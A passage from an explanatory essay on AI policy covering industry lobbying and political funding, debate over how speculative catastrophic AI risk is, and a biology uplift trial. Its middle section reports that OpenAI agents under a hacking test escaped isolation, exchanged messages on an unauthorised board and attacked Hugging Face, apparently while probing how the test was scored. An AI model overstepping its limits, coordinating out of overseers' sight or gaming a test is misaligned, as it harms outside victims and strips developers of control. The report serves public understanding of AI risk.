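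On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports AI safeguards and funds three super PACs. Anthropic specified that its money could not be used to influence federal elections. The group has nevertheless sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, which Transformer concludes must have come from other donors. Public First Action has not named those donors, although its first policy priority is accountability and transparency. Leading the Future names its own donors but funds Build American AI, a non-profit that does not name its donors.

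Most of the industry's leaders therefore spent the years after 2023 resisting or softening rules on frontier models. OpenAI moved back towards regulation on 9 September 2026, when it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Those rules could be stricter than the state laws or could replace them with something milder. The companies' record is strong evidence against the idea that they used think tanks to obtain licences. It is more consistent with another fear, common among the experts Wei and his colleagues interviewed, that companies would use their influence to get weak regulation or none. A licence could still have hurt the challenger in the table, whether or not the leader had asked for it.

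### How speculative the danger is now

The charge that catastrophic risk distracted from other harms was strongest while there was little direct evidence of that risk. Venkatasubramanian called the fears "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely they were to come true. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Washington Post article that dismissed existential danger from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk". The paper replies that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't help a legislator judge how likely the danger is.

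In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and they were supposed to stay inside the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and the testing organisation METR published an investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

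This is much better evidence than anything the think tanks had in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues had warned that models might evade human control, and in this case a leading developer lost track of hundreds of agents that were attacking Hugging Face. The attack is also hard to classify as either a present harm or a future catastrophe, because the company was an actual victim and could have used ordinary law against whoever was responsible.

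The attack did not show that AI systems want to take power or could kill large numbers of people. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI had also set them a hacking task, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what the same models would do in an office. A sceptic can fairly describe the episode as a serious security failure. Someone worried about catastrophe can reply that more capable agents pursuing an equally trivial aim could do far more damage, which is plausible but still a forecast.

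The evidence on biological weapons is less alarming. RAND's experiment had tested only written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted real procedures that together resembled the work of building a virus from genetic material. Some participants could use chatbots and the internet, and the others only the internet. Of those with chatbots, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference well within what chance would produce.

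So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The chatbot group did slightly better on most tasks. A later analysis of all tasks combined estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small disadvantage and a large benefit. The trial used models from mid-2025 and tested beginners, who may gain more or less from a chatbot than trained biologists would. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with the far more capable models of 2026.
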